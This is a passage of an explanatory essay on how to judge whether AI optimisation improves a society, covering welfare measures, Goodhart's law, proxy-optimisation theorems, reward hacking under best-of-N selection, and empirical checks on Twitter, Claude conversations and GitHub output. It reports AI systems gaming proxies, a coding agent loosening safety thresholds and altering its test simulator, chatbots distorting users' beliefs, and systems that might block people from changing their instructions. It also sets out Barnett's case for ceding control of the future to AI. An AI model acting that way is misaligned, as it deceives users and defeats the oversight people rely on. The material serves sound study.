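So far everyone in the invented economy has had the same income. Suppose the AI path still produces a mean income of 432 after 30 years, but nine people in ten stay at 100 and the tenth gets the rest. In a group of ten, total income is 4,320, so the tenth person has 3,420.

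The mean counts an extra 10 the same whoever receives it, though it would do more for somebody on 100 than for somebody on 3,420. One common adjustment is to average the logarithms of people's incomes, so that doubling anyone's income counts the same. Converting that average back into an income gives the geometric mean, which here is (100⁹ × 3,420)^(1/10), or about 142.

| Income after 30 years (today = 100) | Slower path, shared equally | AI path, shared equally | AI path, one in ten takes the gains |
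|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 181 | 432 | 432 |
| Geometric mean | 181 | 432 | 142 |
| Middle person's income | 181 | 432 | 100 |

By the geometric mean, the unequal AI path is better than today's condition but worse than the equally shared slower path. By the arithmetic mean, it is much better than both. Nine people in ten are no better off than today and have 81 less than they would have had on the slower path, even though the economy has more than quadrupled.

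This result depends on the slower path sharing its gains equally, which real economies seldom do. If one person in ten took all the gains there too, that person would have 910 and the geometric mean would be about 125, putting the AI path ahead again. A critic who compares an unequal AI-optimised society with an equal alternative has to explain why the alternative would be equal.

The inequality would also be fairly cheap to correct. If the tenth person gave about 8% of her income to the other nine, they would have 132 each and the geometric mean would reach 181. Raising each of them to 181 would cost her 729, or 21% of her income, and leave her with 2,691. The AI path could therefore make everyone better off than the slower one, but only if she pays, which depends on whether the other nine still have the influence to make her.

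### Future people and artificial ones

The ten people in the example are all alive at the end of the 30 years, but most of the people the choice affects may not have been born yet. A child born in year 10 of the AI path had no wants in 2026, so an assessor who relied on the wants of that year would be judging her life by what her parents wanted. A list of capabilities is easier to apply, because an assessor can ask whether she can read, leave home or change her mind, whatever she grew up wanting.

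An assessor also has to decide how much weight to give future welfare. Economists often discount it at a constant annual rate. At 2% a year, welfare a century away counts for about 14% as much as welfare today, so a policy that pleased the present generation could be judged an improvement even if it did a great deal of harm later.

AI systems might also have interests of their own. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility in a formula for total welfare:

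W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λ·V(X_A)] dt

Here U(C_Y) is the welfare that people get from what they consume, and r is the discount rate. X_A is roughly the unverified work by AI agents that departs from what people intended, plus the resources it uses. If 40% of 1,000 units of agent labour is unverified and one tenth of that is misaligned, X_A is 40. The "identity parameter" λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, which Catalini and colleagues call the parasite view, AI is a tool and its unverified consumption is pure waste. At 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and their consumption counts as the welfare of the next generation. Human consumption could then fall to zero without the outcome being bad, provided the successors did well enough.

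Suppose human welfare is 100 on the slower path, where humans lose no resources to AI agents, and 70 on the AI path. Suppose also that the agents' consumption on the AI path would add 60 if it counted in full. If λ is the weight given to that consumption, total welfare on the AI path is 70 + 60λ, so the AI path is better when λ is above 0.5. An assessor cannot determine from economic data whether λ should be above or below 0.5.

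The formula makes the disagreement easy to see, but λ is attached to a quantity that depends on whether somebody has checked an AI system's work. Whether the system has interests surely doesn't depend on that. A well-supervised system that could suffer would get no weight, and at λ = 1 unfeeling programs filing lawsuits that nobody wanted would count as living good lives. It would be better to ask separately which systems can fare well or badly, and how they are faring. If they are faring badly, counting them would make the AI path look worse. Ruan's theory covers only people and the planet for now, but would need revision if credible evidence of AI sentience appeared. This is a reasonable default, though it could fail badly if the evidence came after society had built a billion such systems.

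Matthew Barnett goes much further. He thinks that AI systems with goals of their own will probably be conscious and share many human moral concepts. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls it largely arbitrary to privilege human values over theirs. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, just as he would be happy to give some to human children who did not share his exact values.

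He also objects to how people use the word "disempowerment". In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he pointed out that the word could describe a world in which people receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living. If world income grew a thousandfold and people's share fell to 1%, they would still have ten times as much as today. The paper's author replied on the forum that the term was meant mainly for lasting oppression or extinction, and agreed that the ethical differences were important.

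So people could lose most of their influence and still live well, as many aristocrats did after industry ended their dominance. Barnett's argument makes this conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely. The aristocrats lived under laws that other humans made and enforced, and people who had become unnecessary to the economy would have to hope that whoever enforced the law still respected their property. The comparison with children also depends on the AI systems being conscious, and if they are not, only the hope of a comfortable retirement remains.

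### Four outcomes, several rankings

Clarke sketches four ways Christiano's scenario might end and compares each with today. People may become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly die out, as insects are doing now, which is much worse than today. They may escape disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities, without real freedom or understanding, which is worse. They may keep some influence, as one force among many, which is better. Or they may lead fairly worthwhile lives with the help of AI systems, though without making full use of what the future offers, which is much better. The table ranks these outcomes from 1st (best) to 4th by different standards. The ranks are rough judgements, since Clarke describes each outcome in only a sentence or two.

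| Outcome | Felt experience | Satisfied wants | Goods and capabilities | If AI systems' interests count fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow extinction | 4th | 4th | 4th | Possibly 1st, if the AI systems flourish |
| Addictive virtual realities | 3rd, but possibly 1st if they are pleasant | 3rd by today's wants, possibly 1st by the users' own | 3rd | Depends on how the AI systems fare |
| Some human influence | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | Depends on how the AI systems fare |
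| Worthwhile lives | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st, unless the assisting systems suffer |

The virtual realities change rank the most. Clarke calls them unrewarding, so they rank low by any standard based on experience, but a hedonist would rank them higher if they were slightly more rewarding. A desire theorist who consulted only the users might already rank them first, because an addict wants the next session. Judged by a list of capabilities, they stay third however pleasant they become, because their users are healthy but not free.

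Slow extinction ranks last on every human standard only if future people count. If a gentle decline took 300 years, nobody alive today would lose anything by it, so someone who cared only about present people could rank it alongside the worthwhile lives. Most people would see this as a reason to reject the view that only present people count. Extinction could also rank first on the successor view, so it matters a great deal whether the successors would feel anything.

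The ranking of some human influence and worthwhile lives could also reverse. Clarke's 1% share of the long-run future applies to the first outcome. He gives no figure for the second, which anyone adding up welfare across all future lives would need. For people living at the time, worthwhile lives are the better outcome by all three human standards. But in Clarke's description, that outcome comes about because people kept correcting the proxies that AI systems pursued, until those proxies captured much of what people value.

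## How optimising a measure makes it a worse guide

People can keep correcting a proxy only if they notice when it goes wrong, and noticing gets harder once AI systems are rewarded for moving it. The mayor's crime figures, for example, are weaker evidence about crime than they would be if the city rewarded nobody for lowering them.

Some invented probabilities show how much rewarding a measure can weaken it as evidence of improvement. Suppose that, without any reward, reported crime falls by a third in 40% of cities where crime has really dropped and in 5% of cities where it hasn't. A resident who initially thought a real drop as likely as not should be 89% confident of one after seeing that fall. Now suppose the cities reward AI systems for lowering the figure, and it falls by a third in 90% of the improved cities and 60% of the others. The same fall should then leave her only 60% confident.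 But the absence of such a fall becomes stronger evidence that crime hasn't dropped. The chance of a real drop is then 20% if the systems are rewarded for lowering the figure, compared with 39% if nobody rewards it.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy. Some targets remain useful for a long time, so an assessor who knows that a measure might fail also needs to know how.

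### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. *Regressional* Goodhart arises because every inexact measure contains some noise. Suppose a ministry picks the schools with the best exam results to train other schools' teachers. Good results come from good teaching but also from luck, such as an unusually able year group, so the ministry selects for both. If teaching and luck vary equally across schools, then when a school scores 20 points above average, about 10 of those points come from luck. The school is still a better choice than one picked at random.

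*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. Pupils who practise for two hours a day may learn more than those who practise for one, so practice time is a fair proxy for learning. If an AI tutor got them to practise for nine hours, a level nobody had studied, they might be too tired to learn anything.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on a measure weakens its connection with the goal. If a teacher coaches her class in exam technique, their scores rise, but a high score becomes weaker evidence that a pupil knows the subject. This can happen even if she correctly understood how scores related to knowledge beforehand, because her coaching changes that relationship.

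*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people or AI systems with their own aims. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it is meant to measure.

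An assessor can often allow for regressional Goodhart by discounting good results. The other three mechanisms are more serious because improving the measure can make what it stood for worse. AI could strengthen all four because it can search through more options and reach more extreme ones, and because one firm can use it to learn what another firm's system rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the size of these effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the measure.

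### What happens to the things nobody counts

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case with a model of a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The model assumes that:

- the human cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each;
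- the attributes share a resource limit, so raising any one of them uses some of it up;
- each attribute has a minimum level;
- the robot's proxy counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each attribute it counts;
- the robot eventually raises the proxy as far as it will go, by whatever route.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute, and so raise the proxy. The proxy would not have been at its highest, which contradicts the assumption that the state was final. The robot needs no hostility to the uncounted attributes, since taking resources from them does not lower the proxy.

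A minimum may be tolerable, as it would be if the law guaranteed everyone six weeks' holiday. The second theorem therefore concerns how bad things can get. For any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes the human's utility to that level or below it, provided an uncounted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the problem meets a condition called compactness. Loosely, this means that continually changing the world in one direction eventually either exhausts the available resources or pushes utility below any given level.

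Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from increasing it slightly, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if, among other things, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Resources then keep going to attributes that are already plentiful, where they add less and less utility.

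Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward it only for revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends up below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers reward.

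### A case with four attributes

An invented society spreads 100 units of resources over health, consumption, friendship and civic life. The value of each is the square root of what it receives, so an equal split gives each 25 units and a value of 5, for a total of 20. AI systems then take over and maximise a proxy that counts only health and consumption.

| | Resources | Proxy | True value | True value of an equal split |
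|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, split equally | 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised, resources doubled | 200 | 20 | 20 | 28.3 |
| Proxy maximised, resources tripled | 300 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 34.6 |

With the same resources, the proxy rises by 41% while true value falls by 29%. If AI doubles resources, people are exactly as well off as before, although the proxy has doubled. If it triples them, people are better off than today but still 10.1 units of value short of what the same resources could have given them. Under these assumptions, a society that counts two attributes out of four always gets about 71% of the value it could have had. If it counted only one, it would need four times today's resources to make people as well off as they are today.

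The same calculation applies to the invented economy with growth of 2% or 5% if income is treated as the resource. In year 30, the slower path has an income of 181, which gives a value of 26.9 when split equally among the attributes. The AI path has an income of 432, which gives 29.4 when spent on only two attributes. That is higher than both today's value and the slower path's, but an equal split of the same income would have given 41.6. If the switch to two attributes happens at the start, the AI path takes about 14 years to regain today's value and 24 to overtake the slower path. In year 20, people on the AI path would be better off than today but worse off than on the slower path. Assuming an equal split on the slower path is generous to it, because human institutions also neglect things they don't measure.

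If total resources stay at 100 and shift gradually away from friendship and civic life, most of the harm comes late. By the time each has fallen from 25 units to 5, the proxy has made 82% of its eventual gain, but true value has suffered only 36% of its eventual loss. Taking the last unit from each adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes 1.86 from true value. A rule protecting that last unit would therefore barely lower the AI systems' proxy score, but somebody would have to know that friendship and civic life were the things to protect.

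### When zero is ruinous, and when nothing competes

If the value of each attribute is the square root of its allocation, leaving one at zero is wasteful, but enough of another can make up for it. This seems wrong for some attributes, such as clean water, which better entertainment cannot replace. If the value is instead the logarithm of the allocation, an attribute at zero makes the total minus infinity, even if resources double or triple.

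Even a small guaranteed amount makes a great difference. If friendship and civic life keep one unit each, the society can regain its original value once health and consumption have 625 units each, which takes about 12.5 times today's resources. If they keep only a tenth of a unit each, it takes about 125 times today's resources. So two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite verdicts on the AI path because they disagree about whether civic life can survive on very little.

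The theorem does not apply when attributes draw on separate resources. Suppose AI finds 50 new units that are useful only for health and consumption, such as better drugs and cheaper materials, and leaves the rest alone. True value rises from 20 to 24.1, by exactly as much as the proxy. Neglecting friendship frees nothing that could go into health, so the AI systems would gain nothing by reducing it, though they would have no reason to look after it either.

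Improving one attribute can also improve another. Economists call two tasks complements when effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes when it makes the other harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) connects this distinction with the design of AI rewards. Health and friendship are probably complements to some extent, since people who feel well find it easier to go out. But even if AI triples the supply of goods, people's time and attention will still be limited, so growth is less likely to prevent a decline in friendship than the table suggests.

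### Whether the theorem proves the right thing

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that attributes the measure leaves out fall to their minimum, but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of why this is bad. It is too weak in one respect, because it guarantees harm only if some minimum is low enough, and the actual minimum may not be. In Neth's example, a society starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, and true utility is their sum. Maximising happiness alone raises happiness to about 4.25 units and reduces beauty to zero, which is lopsided but still better than the original total of 4.

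In another respect compactness is too strong, because it excludes any account of value that limits how bad things can get. Maximising a proxy can do harm even if such a limit exists. In the square-root case, for example, value can never fall below zero, so the unlimited harm of the second theorem is impossible, yet people still lose 29% of what they had.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: every feasible state that is best by true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum.
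- *Actual Balance*: today, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today.

Maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best achievable state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if Actual Balance holds. The two comparisons correspond closely to two of the baselines described earlier, the best achievable use of resources and today's condition. Neither involves the slower path, because Neth's model has only one path.

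Both conditions also require less agreement about value than compactness does. For Actual Balance, people need only rank states from worse to better, without saying by how much. Actual Balance is plausible where today's arrangements are reasonably well rounded, and less so where they are terrible. It is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the four-attribute case, it stops holding once resources exceed about 133 units, because a society could then lose friendship entirely and still be better off than today by dividing all its resources among the other three attributes. But if AI systems maximise health and consumption, people remain worse off than today until resources reach 200.

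### When a proxy is still worth using

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility from maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is today's true utility minus the true utility from maximising the proxy. With 100 units, both losses are 5.9. With 300 units, the ideal loss rises to 10.1, while the actual loss is −4.5, a gain of 4.5. As AI makes the invented society richer, there is a stronger case both that it has improved on the past and that it is wasting its opportunities.

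An actual loss below zero means that maximising the proxy is better than leaving things as they are. It may even be the best choice, because finding out what people value also takes resources. If a city would have to spend more on measuring civic life than the city loses by ignoring it, the city should use the simpler proxy. A proxy can also help when it directs resources to something neglected. If the invented society had started with 10 units each for health and consumption and 40 each for the others, its value would have been 19.0. Maximising the proxy would first have raised this to 20, as the allocations evened out, and then reduced it to 14.1.

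This suggests changing the proxy before it does harm, which is one of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. The other is to require the robot not to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy ranks states correctly while those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot has to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed. Limiting all changes to the world would remove the need to list them, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

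To change the proxy, the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy made up of the attributes that are then most sensitive. If the robot may waste resources, the human can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off at once. If it wastes nothing, each new proxy brings a real improvement for a while. In the example above, the human would reward health and consumption until all four attributes had 25 units. The sensitivities would then be equal, so no choice of two attributes could help and the robot would have to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state. The human rewards the most and least sensitive attributes together, and the robot holds the others constant.

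The method works only if the robot is slow enough for people to keep up and doesn't prevent them from changing its instructions. Both conditions could fail in an AI-optimised society whose members can't follow what its systems are doing. Neth adds that choosing each new proxy requires knowing every attribute's sensitivity, and that anyone who could measure all of these sensitivities would have little need for a proxy.

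He prefers a more modest rule, which is to use the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. People would need to know only whether life was improving, not by how much. Even that may be too hard to tell, because harm can arrive late and may have other causes. If friendship declines after ten years of AI-run media, the cause could be the media, longer working hours or an ageing population. Clarke's worry about ambiguity applies to this rule, since nobody will stop if they can't agree that things are getting worse.

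### How fast the gap opens

These theorems concern the long run and give no dates. More recent work examines how true value changes as optimisation gets stronger, mostly in *best-of-N selection*, where a system generates N options and keeps the one that scores highest on a proxy. The options are usually answers from a language model, but they could be tax policies or advertising campaigns. A society also has people who react to what is chosen and prices that may restrain the systems making the choices, so the general patterns are more useful to an assessor than the exact numbers.

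Selecting more strongly by an imperfect proxy can make true value rise and then fall, but true value can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every option. This proxy still ranks the options correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for the selection methods it covers, true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so if it rises and then starts to fall, stronger selection will not bring it back.

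Much depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors, which statisticians describe by the *tail* of the error's distribution. A heavy tail means that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. *Whether or Where?* (2026) works out what happens to the chosen option as N grows:

| Tail of the proxy's error | Effect of choosing from more options |
|---|---|
| Heavy | True value peaks, then falls back towards the average of all options |
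| Exponential | True value levels off |
| Gaussian (the bell curve) | True value keeps rising, at a steeply increasing cost |

In one Gaussian case, the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(2 log N), where N is the number of options. Halving it requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 options to 100 million. With heavy tails, an optimiser that searches hard enough chooses about as well as random selection would, even though its proxy score is very high.

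*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the turning point comes. Suppose correct answers score higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A few wrong answers will then score extremely well, and a wide enough search will find them. If μ is the average score, σ its spread, and c and w stand for correct and wrong, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

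n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Suppose the averages differ by 1. The wrong answers catch up after about 7 options if the spreads differ by 0.5, and after nearly 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The formula is approximate and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Still, a modest mistake about the spreads could lead a government to think a proxy was safe for thousands of options when it was safe for about seven.

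Checking whether a proxy still correlates with the goal, for instance whether the highest-scoring schools teach best, could mislead an assessor in either direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among top scorers falls towards zero while the goal keeps rising. In this case, which they call "benign" Goodhart, the schools with the best exam results would be excellent, though their exact order would mean little.

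They also construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the threshold for the proxy rises. The error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur with poor results on the goal. When the proxy must exceed a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is roughly proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts that value to about a quarter if b is 3 and about an eighth if b is 4, so in this case it falls faster when the tail is lighter. This single constructed example shows that knowing the tail is no use without knowing how errors and true quality are related.

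A 2023 experiment described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some support for the rise and fall. A fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges while researchers optimised a system against an imperfect copy of the judges' preferences. The gold score first rose with the square root of a measure of how far the system had moved from its starting behaviour, so four times the movement brought only twice the gain. The score then declined. This resembles the content-recommendation simulation, although the judge in this experiment was itself a model.

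The gap may also widen as AI systems do more kinds of things. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on an older result in economics, that workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. It argues that as an AI agent gains tools, the number of ways its work can go well or badly grows with the number of combinations of tools, while the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. With one check per tool, evaluators could cover 22% of the 45 pairs that ten tools make, but only 2% of the 4,950 pairs that a hundred tools make. The conclusion follows from these growth rates, which the paper assumes. If most combinations are harmless, or one check can cover many of them, coverage of what matters could fall much less.

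*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes does catastrophically badly unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, a system that acts at random is harmless. For example, an electricity company might reward a coding agent for reducing outages. A capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code, neither of which an incompetent agent could do.

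So much information is needed because the designer must describe safe outcomes and also alternatives in case the preferred ones turn out to be impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that this might take millions or billions of descriptions, each perhaps terabytes long. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is surely too pessimistic, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that another would be too. The paper also considers groups of outcomes with equal value and argues that grouping hardly helps, but this argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If "the lights stay on" is a group that an agent can nearly always reach in some way, the designer mostly doesn't need to describe alternatives.

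The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Even when people can convey very little about what they want, optimising some proxy by a limited amount will leave them better off than before. The theorem proves that such an amount exists but gives no way of finding it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. To know the tail of the error, people would have to compare the proxy with their true goal, and if they could write that goal down, they would not need a proxy. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, set early enough to leave a safety margin. It treats severe failure as a plausible default because the error can grow in any direction the proxy leaves open. This is an argument about what is likely, not a measurement, and a limit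 set too early would give up gains in health and income. A society that optimises gradually might notice the turning point soon after passing it, but only if it also monitors something that its AI systems are not rewarded for.

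## Checking whether measured gains are real

To check whether a measured gain is real, an assessor needs evidence other than what the AI systems are rewarded for producing. This evidence can come from the staff who compile the figures, from users who have had time to think, or from the results the work was meant to achieve. Researchers have tried such checks on police departments, social media, chatbots and software, and have found several kinds of gap between a measure and its purpose.

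### Asking the people who produce the figures

In the CompStat case, New York's officers put the true fall in crime at about 40%, half the official figure. Officers are good witnesses to manipulation because they know how a burglary can be recorded as lost property. They are less reliable about its scale, since each sees only part of the city and some may have a grudge against their chief. An assessor could compare their estimate with records that the police don't write, such as insurance claims for stolen cars or hospital admissions for stab wounds. If those also fell by about 40%, that would support the officers' estimate, while a 70% fall would suggest it was too low.

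Clarke notes that people did eventually catch the tampering with CompStat. He thinks tampering in human institutions tends to get caught because outsiders can partly understand how they work, and he expects tampering by machine-learning systems to be harder to catch. An AI police service might also have no disgruntled veterans to interview. Clarke points out that an institution made of AI systems wouldn't need staff to work their way up, since the "CEO" could copy itself onto the "intern". Interviewing both would then reveal little more than interviewing one.

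Rohin Shah doubted that AI institutions would work like this. He expected the systems to specialise, like graduates in different subjects, and probably to communicate in ordinary language. Ofer worried that a company's AI adviser and its regulator's might influence each other through channels that nobody recognised as communication. If Shah is right, an assessor could read the systems' messages. These might be better evidence than interviews, as long as they accurately describe what the systems do.

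### Asking users what they wanted

Social media companies can easily measure what people click on or linger over, but people might not choose the same things if asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

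In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the tweets usually vary). They were also more partisan and hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, more engagement did not mean that users were getting more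 of what they said they wanted.

The survey worked as a check because the algorithm wasn't optimised to get good answers to it. That doesn't mean Twitter should rank tweets by those answers. When Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Giving people the tweets they say they want might therefore make Twitter more pleasant to read but narrow their view of politics.

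The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each answered questions about a single moment. The algorithm had also already influenced the chronological baseline, because people follow accounts it has shown them and writers learn which tweets spread. Comparing the two sets of tweets could therefore understate how much the algorithm had changed what people saw.

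### Reading the conversations behind the ratings

AI companies often ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated this way. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The AI might distort the user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or make decisions for them that ought to reflect their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. In some severe cases, the AI told users that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them. In others, users asked it what to say to a romantic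 partner at every step and seemed to send its words unchanged.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |
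| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone did next or what they value. A doctor, for example, could distort a patient's beliefs but usually doesn't. The last two rows count signs of actual harm. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000, but that assumes other assistants and their users resemble Claude and its users, which the researchers doubt.

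They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those where users had actually adopted false beliefs. Where users had acted against their own values, the share was well below average, and users often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harms that users notice, but users who have been talked into a false belief usually rate the conversation well.

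This doesn't prove that users liked the distortion itself, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of human preferences, of the kind companies use in training. It chose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more answers had little effect on how often the chosen one was disempowering. Optimising for raw ratings would be worrying, but optimising for this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't clearly increase disempowerment.

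The study also relied on Claude to judge Claude. More than 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one severity level of a human's. This is more reassuring about broad patterns than about rare events. A classifier that wrongly labelled one in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe would produce a rate of 0.1% even if no conversations were severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

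### Taking the system away

None of this shows what people would have been like without the system. To find out, researchers can change or remove it for some people chosen at random and leave it alone for others. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues of the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. It found no significant effect on how much users disliked their political opponents between two weeks and three months after the study began. An angry tweet may make someone think worse of the other side for a few minutes but have no effect a month later.

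Trials on individuals can also miss effects that depend on everybody using the system. If one woman switches to a chronological feed, politicians and journalists keep writing for the ranked one, so she still sees posts written to rank well. She may also miss things her friends are discussing. Removing the algorithm for a whole country might change what people write, but these trials can't detect that.

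Sharma and colleagues cite two similar trials of AI assistants from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, in which sustained use brought no discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or wellbeing. People in the second trial readily followed the AI's personal advice, so a company that judged its assistant by how often users took its advice would have concluded that it was succeeding. Still, finding no benefit to wellbeing is different from finding harm, and a wellbeing questionnaire might miss other gains, such as finishing a tax return in one evening instead of three.

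### Following the output downstream

An accurate measure can still describe the wrong stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to see how far the gains from AI tools carried through to later stages of the work. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because some present-day developers might be using AI privately.

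The table shows the gains from two types of tool about five to seven months after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
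| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When developers also used autonomous AI agents, the cumulative gain was 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. A firm that judged AI by commits would think it had nearly tripled its output, even if nobody had gamed the metric.

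Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by a bottleneck, since people still review, test and publish the code. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the previous stage produces u times as much and human effort stays the same, a standard version of this model gives the next stage's output as

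(0.75u⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. Even unlimited code would therefore raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Starting from autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code, the formula gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the later stages, which is close to what the table shows. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the model's two parameters to match those figures.

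People may adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would exaggerate its benefits. To estimate this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Commits settled about 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% for interactive AI agents, so busyness probably explains only a small part of the gain. The evidence on releases is thinner because few developers publish them. The estimated gain was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's own interactive agent and for OpenAI's Codex, with wide margins of error.

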